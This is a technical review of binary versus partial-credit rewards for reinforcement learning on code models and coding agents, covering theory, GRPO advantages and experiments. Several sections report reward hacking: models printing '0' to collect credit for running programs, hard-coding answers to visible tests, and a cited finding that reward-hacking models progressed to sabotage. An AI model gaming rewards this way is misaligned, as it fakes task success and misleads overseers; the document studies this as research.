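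The other variant used the pass-rate reward for the first 256 steps and binary reward for the remaining 512. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, practically the same as binary reward throughout. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, needed their warm-up, probably because their model had solved none of its puzzles beforehand. In the main run here, the model trained with binary reward solved 77% of its training problems, so it had plenty of successes to learn from.

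### Updates from groups with no perfect program

Among groups with any signal, 77.5% contained at least three different pass rates, and 47.2% of the programs in these groups scored strictly between 0 and 1. An almost binary pass rate, with programs tending to pass all the tests or none, therefore cannot explain the tie. Li and colleagues instead looked at the direction in which the extra signal moves the model.

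They took an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and selected 392 problems for which the group contained no perfect program. For each one, the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 supplied a reference program, $y_{\text{full}}$, that passed every test. They then made one small trial update from the group's 16 failed programs and measured how the log-probability of the reference changed:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{16} A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad \Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y_{\text{full}} \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{full}} \mid x)$$

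For a small step size $\eta$, a first-order expansion gives

$$\Delta \approx \eta \sum_{i=1}^{16} A_i \left\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{full}} \mid x) \right\rangle$$

The dot product is large when making program $y_i$ more likely also makes the reference more likely. The update therefore helps if the programs most like the reference in this sense have above-average pass rates.

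In most groups the update barely helped, with changes close to zero. For comparison, the team added a rewritten version of the reference to each group and gave it a reward of 1, which made the reference noticeably more likely under both binary and partial-credit rewards. In groups without a perfect program, partial credit provided a signal where binary reward has none, but that signal helped little.

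This happened because the effects of different failed programs largely cancelled out. In 20 randomly chosen groups, updating on one program at a time showed that some failed programs typically raised the probability of the reference while others lowered it.

The probe has limits. The program added for comparison was a rewrite of the reference program being measured, so a large rise in the reference's likelihood was unsurprising. The reference also came from another model, so an update could bring the policy closer to writing its own correct program without making the reference more likely. A single step also can't show whether many small gains would add up, though the full training runs suggest they add up to little.

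### Pass rate as a measure of closeness

Partial credit can make mediocre programs more likely even when the scores are accurate, but the share of tests passed can also be a poor measure of how close a program is to correct. In one example from Li and colleagues, the task is to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12,345. One program relied on dividing very large integers and passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, which earned it a high advantage. Another was closer to the reference solution but contained a logic error and passed fewer tests. The pass-rate reward made the first program more likely and the second less likely, even though the first approach was a dead end and the second program could be fixed.

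To see how common this is, the team had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the reference. It labelled programs helpful if they were close to the reference and needed only small fixes, and harmful if they used a different core algorithm, were too slow or relied on a shortcut that merely fitted the tests. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds. In 116 of those 318 (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one.

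The second figure is less alarming than it sounds, because one program of each kind among 16 is enough for a group to count, and that can easily happen even when pass rate is a fairly good guide. In the other 202 mixed groups, the best helpful program passed at least as many tests as the best harmful one. The figure also depends heavily on the judge. It fell to 23.0% with GPT-5.4 as judge and the same instructions, and to as low as 21.5% across all combinations of judge and instructions. The share of mixed groups in which a harmful program passed more tests than any helpful one was steadier, between 28.8% and 37.4%. Pass rate is therefore informative, but it often ranks the less promising of two failed programs higher.

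Easy tests are another source of error, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, point out. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if program $i$ passes test $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\rho_j$ be the share of the group that passes test $j$. With $m$ tests, a program's pass rate minus the group mean is

$$r_i - \text{mean}(r) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (s_{ij} - \rho_j)$$

When each program's reward is measured against the group average, a test that every program passes has no effect. Failing a test that 90% of the group passes lowers a program's relative reward by $0.9/m$, where $m$ is the number of tests, and passing a test that only 10% passes raises it by the same amount. A new approach that passes three of these hard tests but fails four of the easy ones therefore scores below the group average on those seven tests.

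Easy tests also far outnumber hard ones. On 53% of the problems in TACO, a large collection of programming problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy for Qwen3-8B, meaning that over 80% of the model's programs passed each one before training.

Wang and colleagues also compared the raw pass rate with binary reward, letting Qwen3-8B revise each program up to three times after receiving the test results. The pass-rate version solved 29.4% of Codeforces contest problems, compared with 31.6% for binary reward, and 29.6% of LiveCodeBench, compared with 30.5%. On the easier HumanEval Plus, the pass-rate version was slightly ahead, at 91.7% to 91.2%. Binary reward achieved these results even though 60–70% of its groups usually provided no training signal. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the type of reward, because the pass-rate version scored each attempt separately while the binary version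 scored the whole sequence.

### Results that favour partial credit

Li and colleagues note that their results cover only Python contest problems and algorithms without PPO's baseline network. Their largest models had 7 billion parameters. They used the same settings for every reward, so the pass-rate reward might do better with its own tuning.

By contrast, Su, Pan and colleagues at Kuaishou (2025) found an advantage for pass-rate reward in *Klear-Reasoner*. They trained an early version of their 8-billion-parameter model on code for 100 steps, and it scored 61.0% on LiveCodeBench with a pass-rate reward and 59.2% with a binary one. They also report higher average rewards during training, but the LiveCodeBench gain is better evidence because partial credit raises the average reward even for an identical set of programs. The gain is consistent with the controlled comparison, where pass-rate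 reward led early under GRPO but the lead disappeared over training that was nearly eight times as long.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, found small gains with a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Their reward is 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and one-tenth of the pass rate for anything in between. They compared it with binary reward on three versions of the training tests:

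| Training tests | Binary reward, LiveCodeBench | Small partial credit, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 65.4% | 66.3% |
| Improved tests | 67.8% | 68.4% |
| Improved tests, without a filter for invalid ones | 66.0% | 67.2% |

The gain was largest without the filter. Even with the filter, manual inspection found that about 10% of the accepted tests were invalid. If a correct program fails because of a faulty test, it gets the same binary reward as any other failing program, but partial credit can still rank it above the others.

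With this reward, the two programs that passed 90% of the tests in the earlier example of eight would get an advantage of −0.16 under GRPO, instead of the +1.05 they get with a plain pass rate, because the perfect program's reward is so much larger. If that program had also passed only 90%, all three would get +0.88. The partial credit therefore matters mainly when no program in the group is perfect. The gains of 0.6 to 1.2 points support using it that way, but they are only weak evidence about the plain pass rate as a reward.

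### Coding agents

A coding agent receives a software project's repository and a description of a bug or missing feature, then reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps. Binary reward is standard for these agents too. In *SWE-Master* (2026), for example, a patch earns 1 only if it passes both the tests for the requested change and the tests that protect existing behaviour.

Most of a repository's tests usually pass before the agent has done anything, which makes the plain pass rate a poor reward. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in the Python networking library aiohttp where the original code passed 65 of 66 tests. Doing nothing would earn 0.985, and a perfect fix only 0.015 more. The agent's first attempt used the right approach but lacked an import, so only 63 tests passed. Under a pass-rate reward, that attempt would have lost twice as much as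 a complete fix could gain.

Testing one behaviour several times also distorts the ranking. A task in pandas, a data analysis library, required three behaviours. One patch got only the first right, but three tests checked that behaviour, so the patch passed 7 of 9 tests in total. Another patch got the other two right, but each had only one test, so it passed 6.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 4,455 repository tasks with eight rollouts each. With the raw pass-rate reward, performance fell below its starting level, and the team stopped the run at step 50. A version with fixed weights for harder tests also collapsed. When they scored a common set of patches by pass rate, the average penalty for breaking existing functions was 3.71 times the average reward for making progress. Late in the raw pass-rate run, the agent was learning to avoid risk, as 58.3%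 of the positive advantage went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged.

Other ways of scoring the same tests avoided the collapse. One took the harmonic mean of two pass rates, one for the requested change and one for existing behaviour, so a patch that achieved none of the requested change earned nothing. Another adapted the weighted reward that Wang and colleagues had designed for contest problems. Xu and colleagues also designed their own reward, which groups tests that pass and fail together. After 200 steps, the models scored as follows on SWE-bench Verified and on the Python part of the harder SWE-bench Pro:

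| Reward | Verified, pass@1 | Verified, pass@4 | Pro, pass@1 | Pro, pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0% | 43.5% | 12.2% | 27.0% |
| Binary | 34.6% | 50.4% | 16.5% | 34.2% |
| Harmonic mean | 34.5% | 51.6% | 16.9% | 32.6% |
| Weighted reward of Wang and colleagues | 34.5% | 49.4% | 19.5% | 36.6% |
| Grouped tests of Xu and colleagues | 35.8% | 51.4% | 19.9% | 36.7% |

The harmonic mean roughly matched binary reward. The two more elaborate schemes scored about 3 points higher on Pro in pass@1 but made little difference on Verified. Adding credit for intermediate versions of a patch raised the last row's pass@1 on Verified to 38.3%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small gaps may not be reliable.

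Partial credit has also worked at a much larger scale. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 tasks. All three work at Surge AI, which supplied the tasks. Their reward is the share of checks for the requested work that the agent passes, so leaving a repository unchanged earns nothing. The reward drops to zero if any test of existing behaviour fails, however many of those checks pass.

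The model improved on all six benchmarks. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which tests adding new features to existing projects. The only training run used the partial reward, with no binary-reward run for comparison, so the results don't show whether the partial reward caused the gains.

The run provides some evidence that credit for near-misses doesn't stop a model from learning to finish its work. Before training, the median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and most failed attempts broke nothing. The training reward would give such an attempt about 0.86, close to full marks, but the model learned to complete more of the tasks.

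## Why can partial credit hold a model at near-misses?

Partial credit can slow a model's learning even if no wrong response scores higher than a correct one. Training favours any response that beats the model's current average, and it acts most strongly on responses the model already writes often. If near-misses are common and correct answers are rare, the model may spend a long time getting better at near-misses. It may also find an easy way to collect partial credit without attempting the task.

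### How a near-miss outgrows a correct answer

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study the first problem in the simplified softmax model described earlier, where each response $y$ to a single prompt has its own score $z_y$. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward $V$, each score changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

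On average, a policy-gradient update changes a response's score (its logit) in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage. A mediocre response has a smaller advantage than the best one, but if it is 20 times as common, its score can still rise much faster.

Suppose the best response earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and a bad one earns −1, and the model writes them 1%, 20% and 79% of the time. The average reward is 0.01 + 0.16 − 0.79 = −0.62. The last column of the table shows what happens if the mediocre response earns −1 instead:

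| Response | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Push on its score | Push if the mediocre response earns −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | +1.62 | +0.016 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.20 | 0.8 | +1.42 | +0.284 | −0.004 |
| Bad | 0.79 | −1 | −0.38 | −0.300 | −0.016 |

With partial credit, the mediocre response's score rises about 18 times as fast as the best one's. The best response's probability rises slightly at first, because both responses take probability from the bad one, but it peaks at about 1.3% and then falls as the mediocre response gains more. If the mediocre response earns −1 instead, the best response's probability grows slowly but steadily and eventually reaches 50%. After the same amount of training with partial credit, the best response is at about 0.3% and the mediocre one at about 99%.

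The best response does eventually become dominant. Once the bad response has almost disappeared, the average reward rises above 0.8 and the mediocre response's advantage turns negative. But the best response then gains probability very slowly, because it is rare and its reward is only 0.2 higher. If it has probability $e$ and the mediocre response has nearly all the rest, $e$ grows at a rate of about $0.4\,e^2$, so the best response takes roughly $2.5/e$ units of time to become dominant.

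GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes part of this problem. In a group with seven near-misses at 0.8 and one correct response, the correct one gets an advantage of +2.65, exactly as it would with a binary reward. But this only helps when the group contains a correct response, and if each response has a 0.3% chance of being correct, only about 2% of groups of eight do. The other groups consist almost entirely of near-misses with equal rewards, so they provide little or no signal, and partial credit can create the zero-signal groups it was supposed to prevent.

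Training makes a near-miss more likely only while it scores above the model's average on that problem. Shang and colleagues call scoring errors benign when the response still scores below that average, since such responses generally become less likely anyway. A partial credit of 0.1 can therefore hold a model back on problems it almost never solves, but training stops favoring those near-misses once the model's average on a problem passes 0.1.

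### How long the delay can last

The main theorem compares two training runs from the same starting point. One gives the mediocre response its true, middling reward, and the other gives it the lowest reward. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting probability of the best response. Shang and colleagues measure how long each run takes to bring the average true reward close to the maximum, and prove that

$$t_{\text{mediocre reward}} \ge c\,\pi_0^{-14/13}, \qquad t_{\text{low reward}} \le C\,\pi_0^{-1}$$

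where $c$ and $C$ don't depend on $\pi_0$. As $\pi_0$ approaches zero, the difference between the two times grows without limit. Earlier theory had shown that a policy takes a long time to leave a suboptimal response once it has concentrated on it. The new proof shows that training can itself produce that concentration.

The theorem assumes exact gradients, very small steps and a single prompt. It also assumes that changing one response's score doesn't change the others', and that every response except the best and the mediocre one earns the same reward, which is zero or less. The starting policy must also be extreme. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the bad responses must together start with between 4% and 8% of the probability, and the best one with less than about one in a million. The mediocre response must therefore start above 90%, so the theorem doesn't cover the example in the table,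 though the example still illustrates the mechanism.

The proven delay is also less dramatic as a ratio of the two bounds, which grows only as $\pi_0^{-1/13}$. If the best response's starting probability fell another millionfold, the ratio would rise about threefold. The actual ratio may be larger, since these are only bounds.

Simulations suggest that the effect also occurs under less extreme conditions. Shang and colleagues used five responses. The best started with a probability of 5%, 10% or 15%, the mediocre one started at 50%, and three bad ones shared the rest. When the mediocre response earned a reward of 0.8, the policy first concentrated on it and stalled, and the stall lasted longer when the best response started with a lower probability. When the mediocre response earned −1, the policy moved directly to the best response. Estimating the gradient from samples gave similar results.

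In the theorem's setting, reward variance starts higher when the mediocre response gets its middling reward, so low starting variance does not explain the delay. The variance collapses during training, as the policy comes to produce almost nothing but that response. A trainer who checks only whether partial credit spreads out the rewards at the start would miss the problem.

### When a near-miss resembles the correct answer

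Responses in a real model share parameters, so Shang and colleagues also give each response a feature vector $\phi(y)$, a list of numbers describing it, and compute its score from that vector and the parameters. The push on a score then includes a contribution from every other response:

$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,A(y)\,\lVert\phi(y)\rVert^2 + \sum_{u \neq y} \pi(u)\,A(u)\,\langle \phi(u), \phi(y)\rangle$$

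The inner product $\langle \phi(u), \phi(y)\rangle$ is positive if the two responses are similar, meaning that an update favouring one also favours the other. It is zero if they are unrelated and negative if they conflict.

If the near-miss and the best response conflict, reinforcing the near-miss directly lowers the best response's score. This lengthens the delay, and from some starting points the average reward never rises above the mediocre level, even though some parameters would make the best response almost certain.

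If the near-miss and the best response are similar, reinforcing the near-miss also makes the best response more likely. Shang and colleagues prove that, for one range of positive similarity, partial credit no longer causes the extra delay. When the similarity is high enough, partial credit can even be necessary, because giving the near-miss the lowest reward also makes the best response less likely, and the policy never gets close to the maximum reward.

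For code, this suggests that partial credit should help when a failed program needs a small fix and hurt when its approach can't solve the problem. Li and colleagues found that pass rates don't reliably distinguish these cases, and that the resulting updates often conflict.

### A test with two instructions

To test the idea on language models, Shang and colleagues took 4,000 ordinary prompts and added the same two instructions to each, such as starting the response with a verb. They repeated this with different pairs of instructions. Partial credit gave a response 0.5 for each instruction it followed, while binary reward gave it 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using 16 prompts per step and 96 rollouts per prompt.

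When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit sometimes taught it only the easier one, while binary reward taught it both. When the model followed both about equally often at the start, both rewards tended to work well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct gave similar results.

GRPO's formula suggests why binary reward can do better here. Suppose the model follows the easy instruction 50% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time, independently. In a large group with partial credit, following the hard instruction raises a rollout's advantage by about 1.9. With binary reward, it raises the advantage by about 10 if the rollout also follows the easy instruction and by nothing otherwise, which averages to about 5. The partial-credit figure is smaller because rewards vary mostly with the easy instruction, and GRPO divides by the standard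 deviation of those rewards. Binary reward gives no signal unless some rollout follows both instructions, but a group of 96 would contain one about 62% of the time.

Once every response follows the easy instruction, partial credit gives 0.5 or 1 where binary reward gives 0 or 1. GRPO turns both into the same advantages, so the choice between them no longer affects training. A model that stays stuck after that point has probably come to follow the hard instruction too rarely for training to reinforce it.

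For some pairs of instructions with very different starting rates, partial credit did as well as binary reward or better. The model quickly learned both instructions with partial credit. With binary reward, it either did the same or failed to learn them, especially when it almost never followed both at the start. The starting rates therefore don't fully determine which reward works better. Shang and colleagues tried multiple pairs for each model and presented those with representative behaviour, so the experiment shows that partial credit can cause a stall but not how often it does.

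### Credit for programs that merely run

A model can also collect partial credit without attempting the task. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve programming contest problems in less common languages, usually with a binary reward. In one experiment with Qwen3-4B and Lua, they also gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without errors but produced wrong output.

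The models learned to exploit this. During training, the average reward from partial credit rose faster than the average from full solutions. The models often announced a "draft" answer and then wrote a program that ignored the problem, for instance by just printing "0". Counting only fully correct programs, the trained models scored as follows:

| Reward | LiveCodeBench problems in Lua | Held-out Codeforces problems in Lua |
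|---|---|---|
| Binary | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| With 0.2 for running, first run | 18.6% | 13.3% |
| With 0.2 for running, second run | 20.2% | 15.6% |

The first column is weak evidence of harm, because two other binary runs with the same settings scored 19.9% and 21.6%. The gap of at least 9 points on the held-out problems is harder to explain by chance, although that test has only 105 problems and the comparison includes just one binary run. Both partial-credit runs still learned something despite the exploit, since they beat the untrained model's score of about 11% on the LiveCodeBench problems.

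Printing "0" is a good strategy on hard problems because it earns 0.2 almost every time, whereas a real attempt may crash and earn nothing. If half of all failed attempts crash and the other half earn 0.2, a real attempt with success probability $p$ earns $p + 0.1(1-p)$ on average, which exceeds 0.2 only when $p$ is above about 11%. Below that, even a model that perfectly maximized its expected reward would print "0", unless it could improve its chances. The mechanism that favours near-misses also favours programs that print "0", since a model can learn to write them almost every time. Models asked to improve a program can similarly learn to copy the input.

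Partial credit for programs that ran was not necessary for learning, even in a language where the model rarely succeeded at first. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B succeeded in only 0.09% of its attempts at the Fortran training problems, or about once every nine steps at 128 rollouts per step. Binary reward and a prompt containing Fortran tips still raised its LiveCodeBench score from about zero to 15%.

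### Are pass/fail rewards harder to exploit?

Pass/fail rewards also have loopholes. Shang and colleagues note that math graders usually don't check the intermediate steps, and that unit tests can't cover every way a program might fail. A model can exploit a test suite by writing a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints stored answers.

When Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tried giving partial credit to programs that passed only the public tests, which are the examples shown to the model, the models were very likely to hard-code the answers. The check behind this credit was pass/fail, so the same programs would have earned the full reward if the public tests had been the only tests. The experiment is evidence that models can game a pass/fail check when they can see the tests, but it doesn't show how often they do so when the tests are hidden.

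In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that every extra component of a reward gives the policy something new to exploit. They consider sparse rewards harder to exploit because such rewards offer fewer degrees of freedom. They don't measure this, but the Lua experiment fits the argument. A model could exploit the partial credit just by writing a program that ran, whereas exploiting the binary reward would have required passing every hidden test without solving the problem.

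However, a successful exploit of a binary reward may be harder to get rid of than one that earns partial credit. Once the model does well enough on a problem, printing "0" for a reward of 0.2 scores below average. A special-cased program earns 1, the same as a real solution, so it never scores below average. If the model finds the cheat more often than the solution, the cheat can crowd out the solution, just as a common correct route crowds out a rare one.

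How soon this happens depends on how likely the model is to write the cheat at the start. Shang and colleagues prove that, for a limited time, mis-scoring responses that are initially improbable has little effect on training. Their bound weakens exponentially with the length of training, so it guarantees little about long runs. Current evidence suggests that models start exploiting partial credit for superficial progress more easily than a pass/fail reward, but that an undetected exploit of a pass/fail reward can do more lasting damage.

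The damage may go beyond lower accuracy. Yang and colleagues cite work by Taylor and colleagues in which models that learned to exploit rewards went on to more serious misbehavior, including sabotage.

### Potential-based shaping

Researchers encountered the same problem long before language models. Adding rewards for progress is called reward shaping, and it can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Klassen's university slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent received a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away from it, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

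Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step, gains 100 for reaching the goal, and gains a bonus of 3 for each step towards it. Stepping forward and then back gives a net gain of 1 point, so the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating these two steps forever without reaching the goal.

The classical solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

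$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. With $\gamma = 1$, the agent gains reward when the potential rises and loses the same amount when it falls. If each step towards the goal raises the potential by 3, stepping forward and back earns +3 and −3, and the agent has still paid 2 for the steps.

Over a whole sequence of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

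$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If every final state has a potential of zero, the right side is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's total reward from that state changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that an extra reward for moves between states must take this form if it is to preserve the best policy in every environment.

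For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and $\gamma$ is usually 1. Suppose the potential is 0 at the prompt, 0.3 after the model has written a correct parser and 0.9 when the program is nearly complete. The model earns 0.3 and then 0.6. When it stops writing, the potential returns to zero and the model loses 0.9. This loss always cancels the credit earned earlier, so a near-miss ends up with no extra reward.

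A bonus on the final answer, such as a pass rate, skips this last step. It in effect gives finished responses different potentials, but the guarantee requires all of them to be zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that this is the only condition on the potential in tasks of finite length. A bonus that the model can earn only once prevents endless loops, but it can still change which sequences of actions the reward favours, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out.

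Potential-based shaping can't replace partial credit in the algorithms compared here. When an algorithm gives each rollout one total reward, valid shaping adds the same constant to every rollout for a prompt, and subtracting the group mean removes it. Shaping can make a difference only if the algorithm credits individual steps or tokens. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes token-level shaping for response length, with a potential based on the predicted remaining length. Unlike a direct penalty on long responses, this spreads information about length over the individual tokens without changing the objective.

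The best potential for a state is the highest reward the agent can still expect from it, and Klassen notes that using this potential would make learning easy. In practice, a trainer might estimate the model's current chance of finishing correctly. But that estimate gives no guidance when the model never succeeds, as with the step-level methods that failed on the path-finding task.

Partial credit on final answers can change the best policy, but it doesn't always. If a model can learn to solve a problem every time, solving it for a reward of 1 still beats a near-miss for 0.8. The best policy can change when the model must choose between a safe near-miss and a risky attempt. If one approach always produces a near-miss and another solves the problem 60% of the time but otherwise earns nothing, partial credit favours the first, which averages 0.8 against 0.6. Binary reward favours the second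 because a near-miss earns nothing.

Preserving the best policy also doesn't guarantee that the model will reach it quickly. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount. In the example with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, lowering the mediocre response's reward from 0.8 to −1 doesn't change which response is best. Training reaches the best response far sooner with that change, even though the mediocre response then scores the same as the bad one.

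## When does partial credit help, and how should it be graded?

Partial credit can help most when a model almost never produces a correct answer, because a binary reward gives it almost nothing to learn from. It also makes sense when a partly right answer is useful in itself, such as a report that meets nine of ten requirements. In both cases, partial credit works only if the score rises as answers get closer to what the trainer wants, and much recent work tries to design such scores.

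### Puzzles the model had never solved

Partial credit succeeds most clearly on DELTA, the set of programming tasks that Sun and colleagues used in their warm-up experiment. Its hardest puzzles are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. A factory can remove the colour at the front of a tape and branch on it, or add a colour at the end. The team invented a text notation for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have already seen any solutions. In the main experiment, the factory had to accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

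Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 742 of these puzzles and tested it on 100 others. With a pass-rate reward alone, scores rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. Binary reward alone had also failed. Training worked only when they began with the pass-rate reward as a warm-up and then switched to binary reward.

At a success rate of 0.01%, sampling 768 programs per step would produce about one success every 13 steps. The warm-up seems to have made successes just common enough for the binary reward to reinforce them, though a rate this low means it didn't teach the model to solve the puzzles. The plateau may come from an easy way to earn partial credit, since a factory that rejects every robot passes every test that expects a rejection.

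A warm-up of 100 steps also helped on a related family of puzzles that the model could occasionally solve from the start. With binary reward alone, the model improved slowly and sometimes regressed. The warm-up made training faster and steadier. On a harder family, the share of tests passed rose modestly and levelled off, but no program passed all its tests. Partial credit can't get the model to a full solution if the programs it favours don't lead to one.

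Easier puzzles can replace the warm-up, as in the path-finding experiment by Prakash and Buvanesh, but only some easier puzzles work. Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on the target puzzles. Training on the family about matching colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of the target puzzles. Training on the other family, which treats colours as binary digits and compares numbers, left the model with a low success rate. A pass-rate warm-up doesn't need related tasks, only tests that a program can pass one at a time.

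### How much the last test should be worth

A trainer who keeps partial credit throughout training has to decide how much a near-miss should earn. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, use

$$R = \left(\frac{k^*}{|T|}\right)^2$$

where $|T|$ is the number of tests and $k^*$ is the number a program passes before its first failure. A program that gets halfway through the tests earns 0.25, and one that gets through 90% of them earns 0.81. With ten tests, passing the first adds 0.01 and passing the last adds 0.19. Fu and colleagues argue that this discourages programs that exploit the early tests and still provides a signal on problems that the model can't fully solve.

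Squaring does less to near-misses than one might expect. The table applies it to the earlier group of eight programs, treating each pass rate as the share of tests passed before the first failure. The last row is an even mix of binary and pass-rate reward:

| Reward | Value at 50% of tests | Value at 90% | GRPO advantage at 90% | GRPO advantage at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
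| Pass rate | 0.50 | 0.90 | +1.05 | +1.31 |
| Squared | 0.25 | 0.81 | +1.08 | +1.57 |
| Half binary, half pass rate | 0.25 | 0.45 | +0.45 | +2.23 |

Squaring mainly moves the half-right programs below the average and leaves the near-misses with almost the same advantage as before. The even mix cuts that advantage by more than half. If no program in the group is perfect, all three graded rewards favour the near-misses.

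Squaring the reward also makes risky attempts more attractive. An approach that always passes 80% of the tests receives 0.8 under a linear reward and 0.64 under a squared one. An approach that either solves the problem or receives nothing therefore has the higher expected reward once its success rate exceeds 64%, instead of 80%.

Fu and colleagues compared three rewards on the same data with Qwen3-4B-2507, testing on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems:

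| Reward | October 2024 to January 2025 (167 problems) | January to March 2025 (175 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7% | 55.2% |
| Binary | 64.2% | 55.4% |
| Linear | 68.2% | 59.9% |
| Squared | 70.4% | 61.6% |

The linear and binary rewards differ by about seven or eight problems on each set. Squaring adds another three or four, a gain that could easily be noise if each row is a single training run. The rewards ranked in the same order when the model could revise each program up to 15 times.

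The training data probably favoured partial credit. About 44% of the examples asked the model to improve one of its own failed programs, so they came disproportionately from problems it found hard. The linear reward also counts only the tests passed before the first failure, unlike the usual pass rate, so a program that fails the first test scores zero even if it passes all the others. This makes the score depend on the order of the tests, but it also prevents a program from getting most of the credit by passing easy tests scattered through the suite.

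### Giving hard tests more weight

Wang and colleagues deal with easy tests directly. They estimate the difficulty of test $j$ from $\rho_j$, the share of the group's programs that pass it, and give it the weight

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha\rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j) + \delta}, \qquad \hat N(\rho_j) = \sum_{j'} e^{-(\rho_j - \rho_{j'})^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

The numerator is larger for tests that few programs pass. The denominator is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate, so fifty easy tests together count for about as much as one. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly difficulty matters, $\sigma$ sets how close two pass rates must be to count as similar, and $\delta$ is a small number that prevents division by zero.

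In a problem with eight tests that 90% of programs pass and two that 10% pass, the easy tests make up 80% of the possible reward under a plain pass rate, but 31% with $\alpha = 1$ and a small $\sigma$. A program that passes both hard tests but only four of the easy ones scores 0.14 below the group average on the plain pass rate, and well above average with the new weights. The weights change as the model improves, because tests it learns to pass become easy.

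The full method, VeRPO, adds this weighted score to a binary reward for passing everything. Wang and colleagues tested each part with Qwen3-8B, which could make up to four attempts at a problem with test results in between. These are the scores with each type of partial credit, alone and combined with the binary reward:

| Partial credit | Codeforces, alone | Codeforces, with binary | LiveCodeBench, alone | LiveCodeBench, with binary |
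|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.7% | – | 30.6% |
| Plain pass rate | 29.4% | 35.8% | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Weighted by difficulty only | 35.2% | 35.1% | 30.3% | 30.6% |
| Full weights | 37.6% | 40.4% | 31.1% | 33.1% |

The full VeRPO method beat standard GRPO with binary reward by 8.8 points on Codeforces, but only part of that gain came from partial credit. The binary part of VeRPO also favours solutions found in fewer attempts, and by itself it beat standard GRPO by about 3 points. Adding weighted partial credit to the binary part gained 5.8 points on Codeforces and 2.4 on LiveCodeBench. Adding the plain pass rate instead gained about 1 point, although the pass rate alone did worse than binary reward.

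Without the correction for the number of tests, weighting by difficulty added almost nothing to the binary reward. Li and colleagues similarly found no gain when they approximated the difficulty weighting in Xiaomi's MiMo. A low pass rate can also be misleading, because a faulty test that accepts only a few wrong programs looks hard and gets a large weight.

### Adding a reward model's score to the test results

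A reward model can estimate how promising a failed program is from its code, which a count of passed tests cannot do. *FLARE* (2026) combines these estimates with the final pass/fail result to train agents that work on whole code repositories. It compares this with a run that used only the pass/fail result but had the same starting model, data, number of rollouts and optimizer settings. Training with the combined reward led to higher scores on all four benchmarks, by 2.8 points on one of them.

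Wang and colleagues had less success with a 7-billion-parameter reward model that scored each attempt at a contest problem. When the model being trained had one attempt per problem, it averaged 0.9 points lower across six benchmark scores than with binary reward. With several attempts per problem, training became unstable and collapsed.

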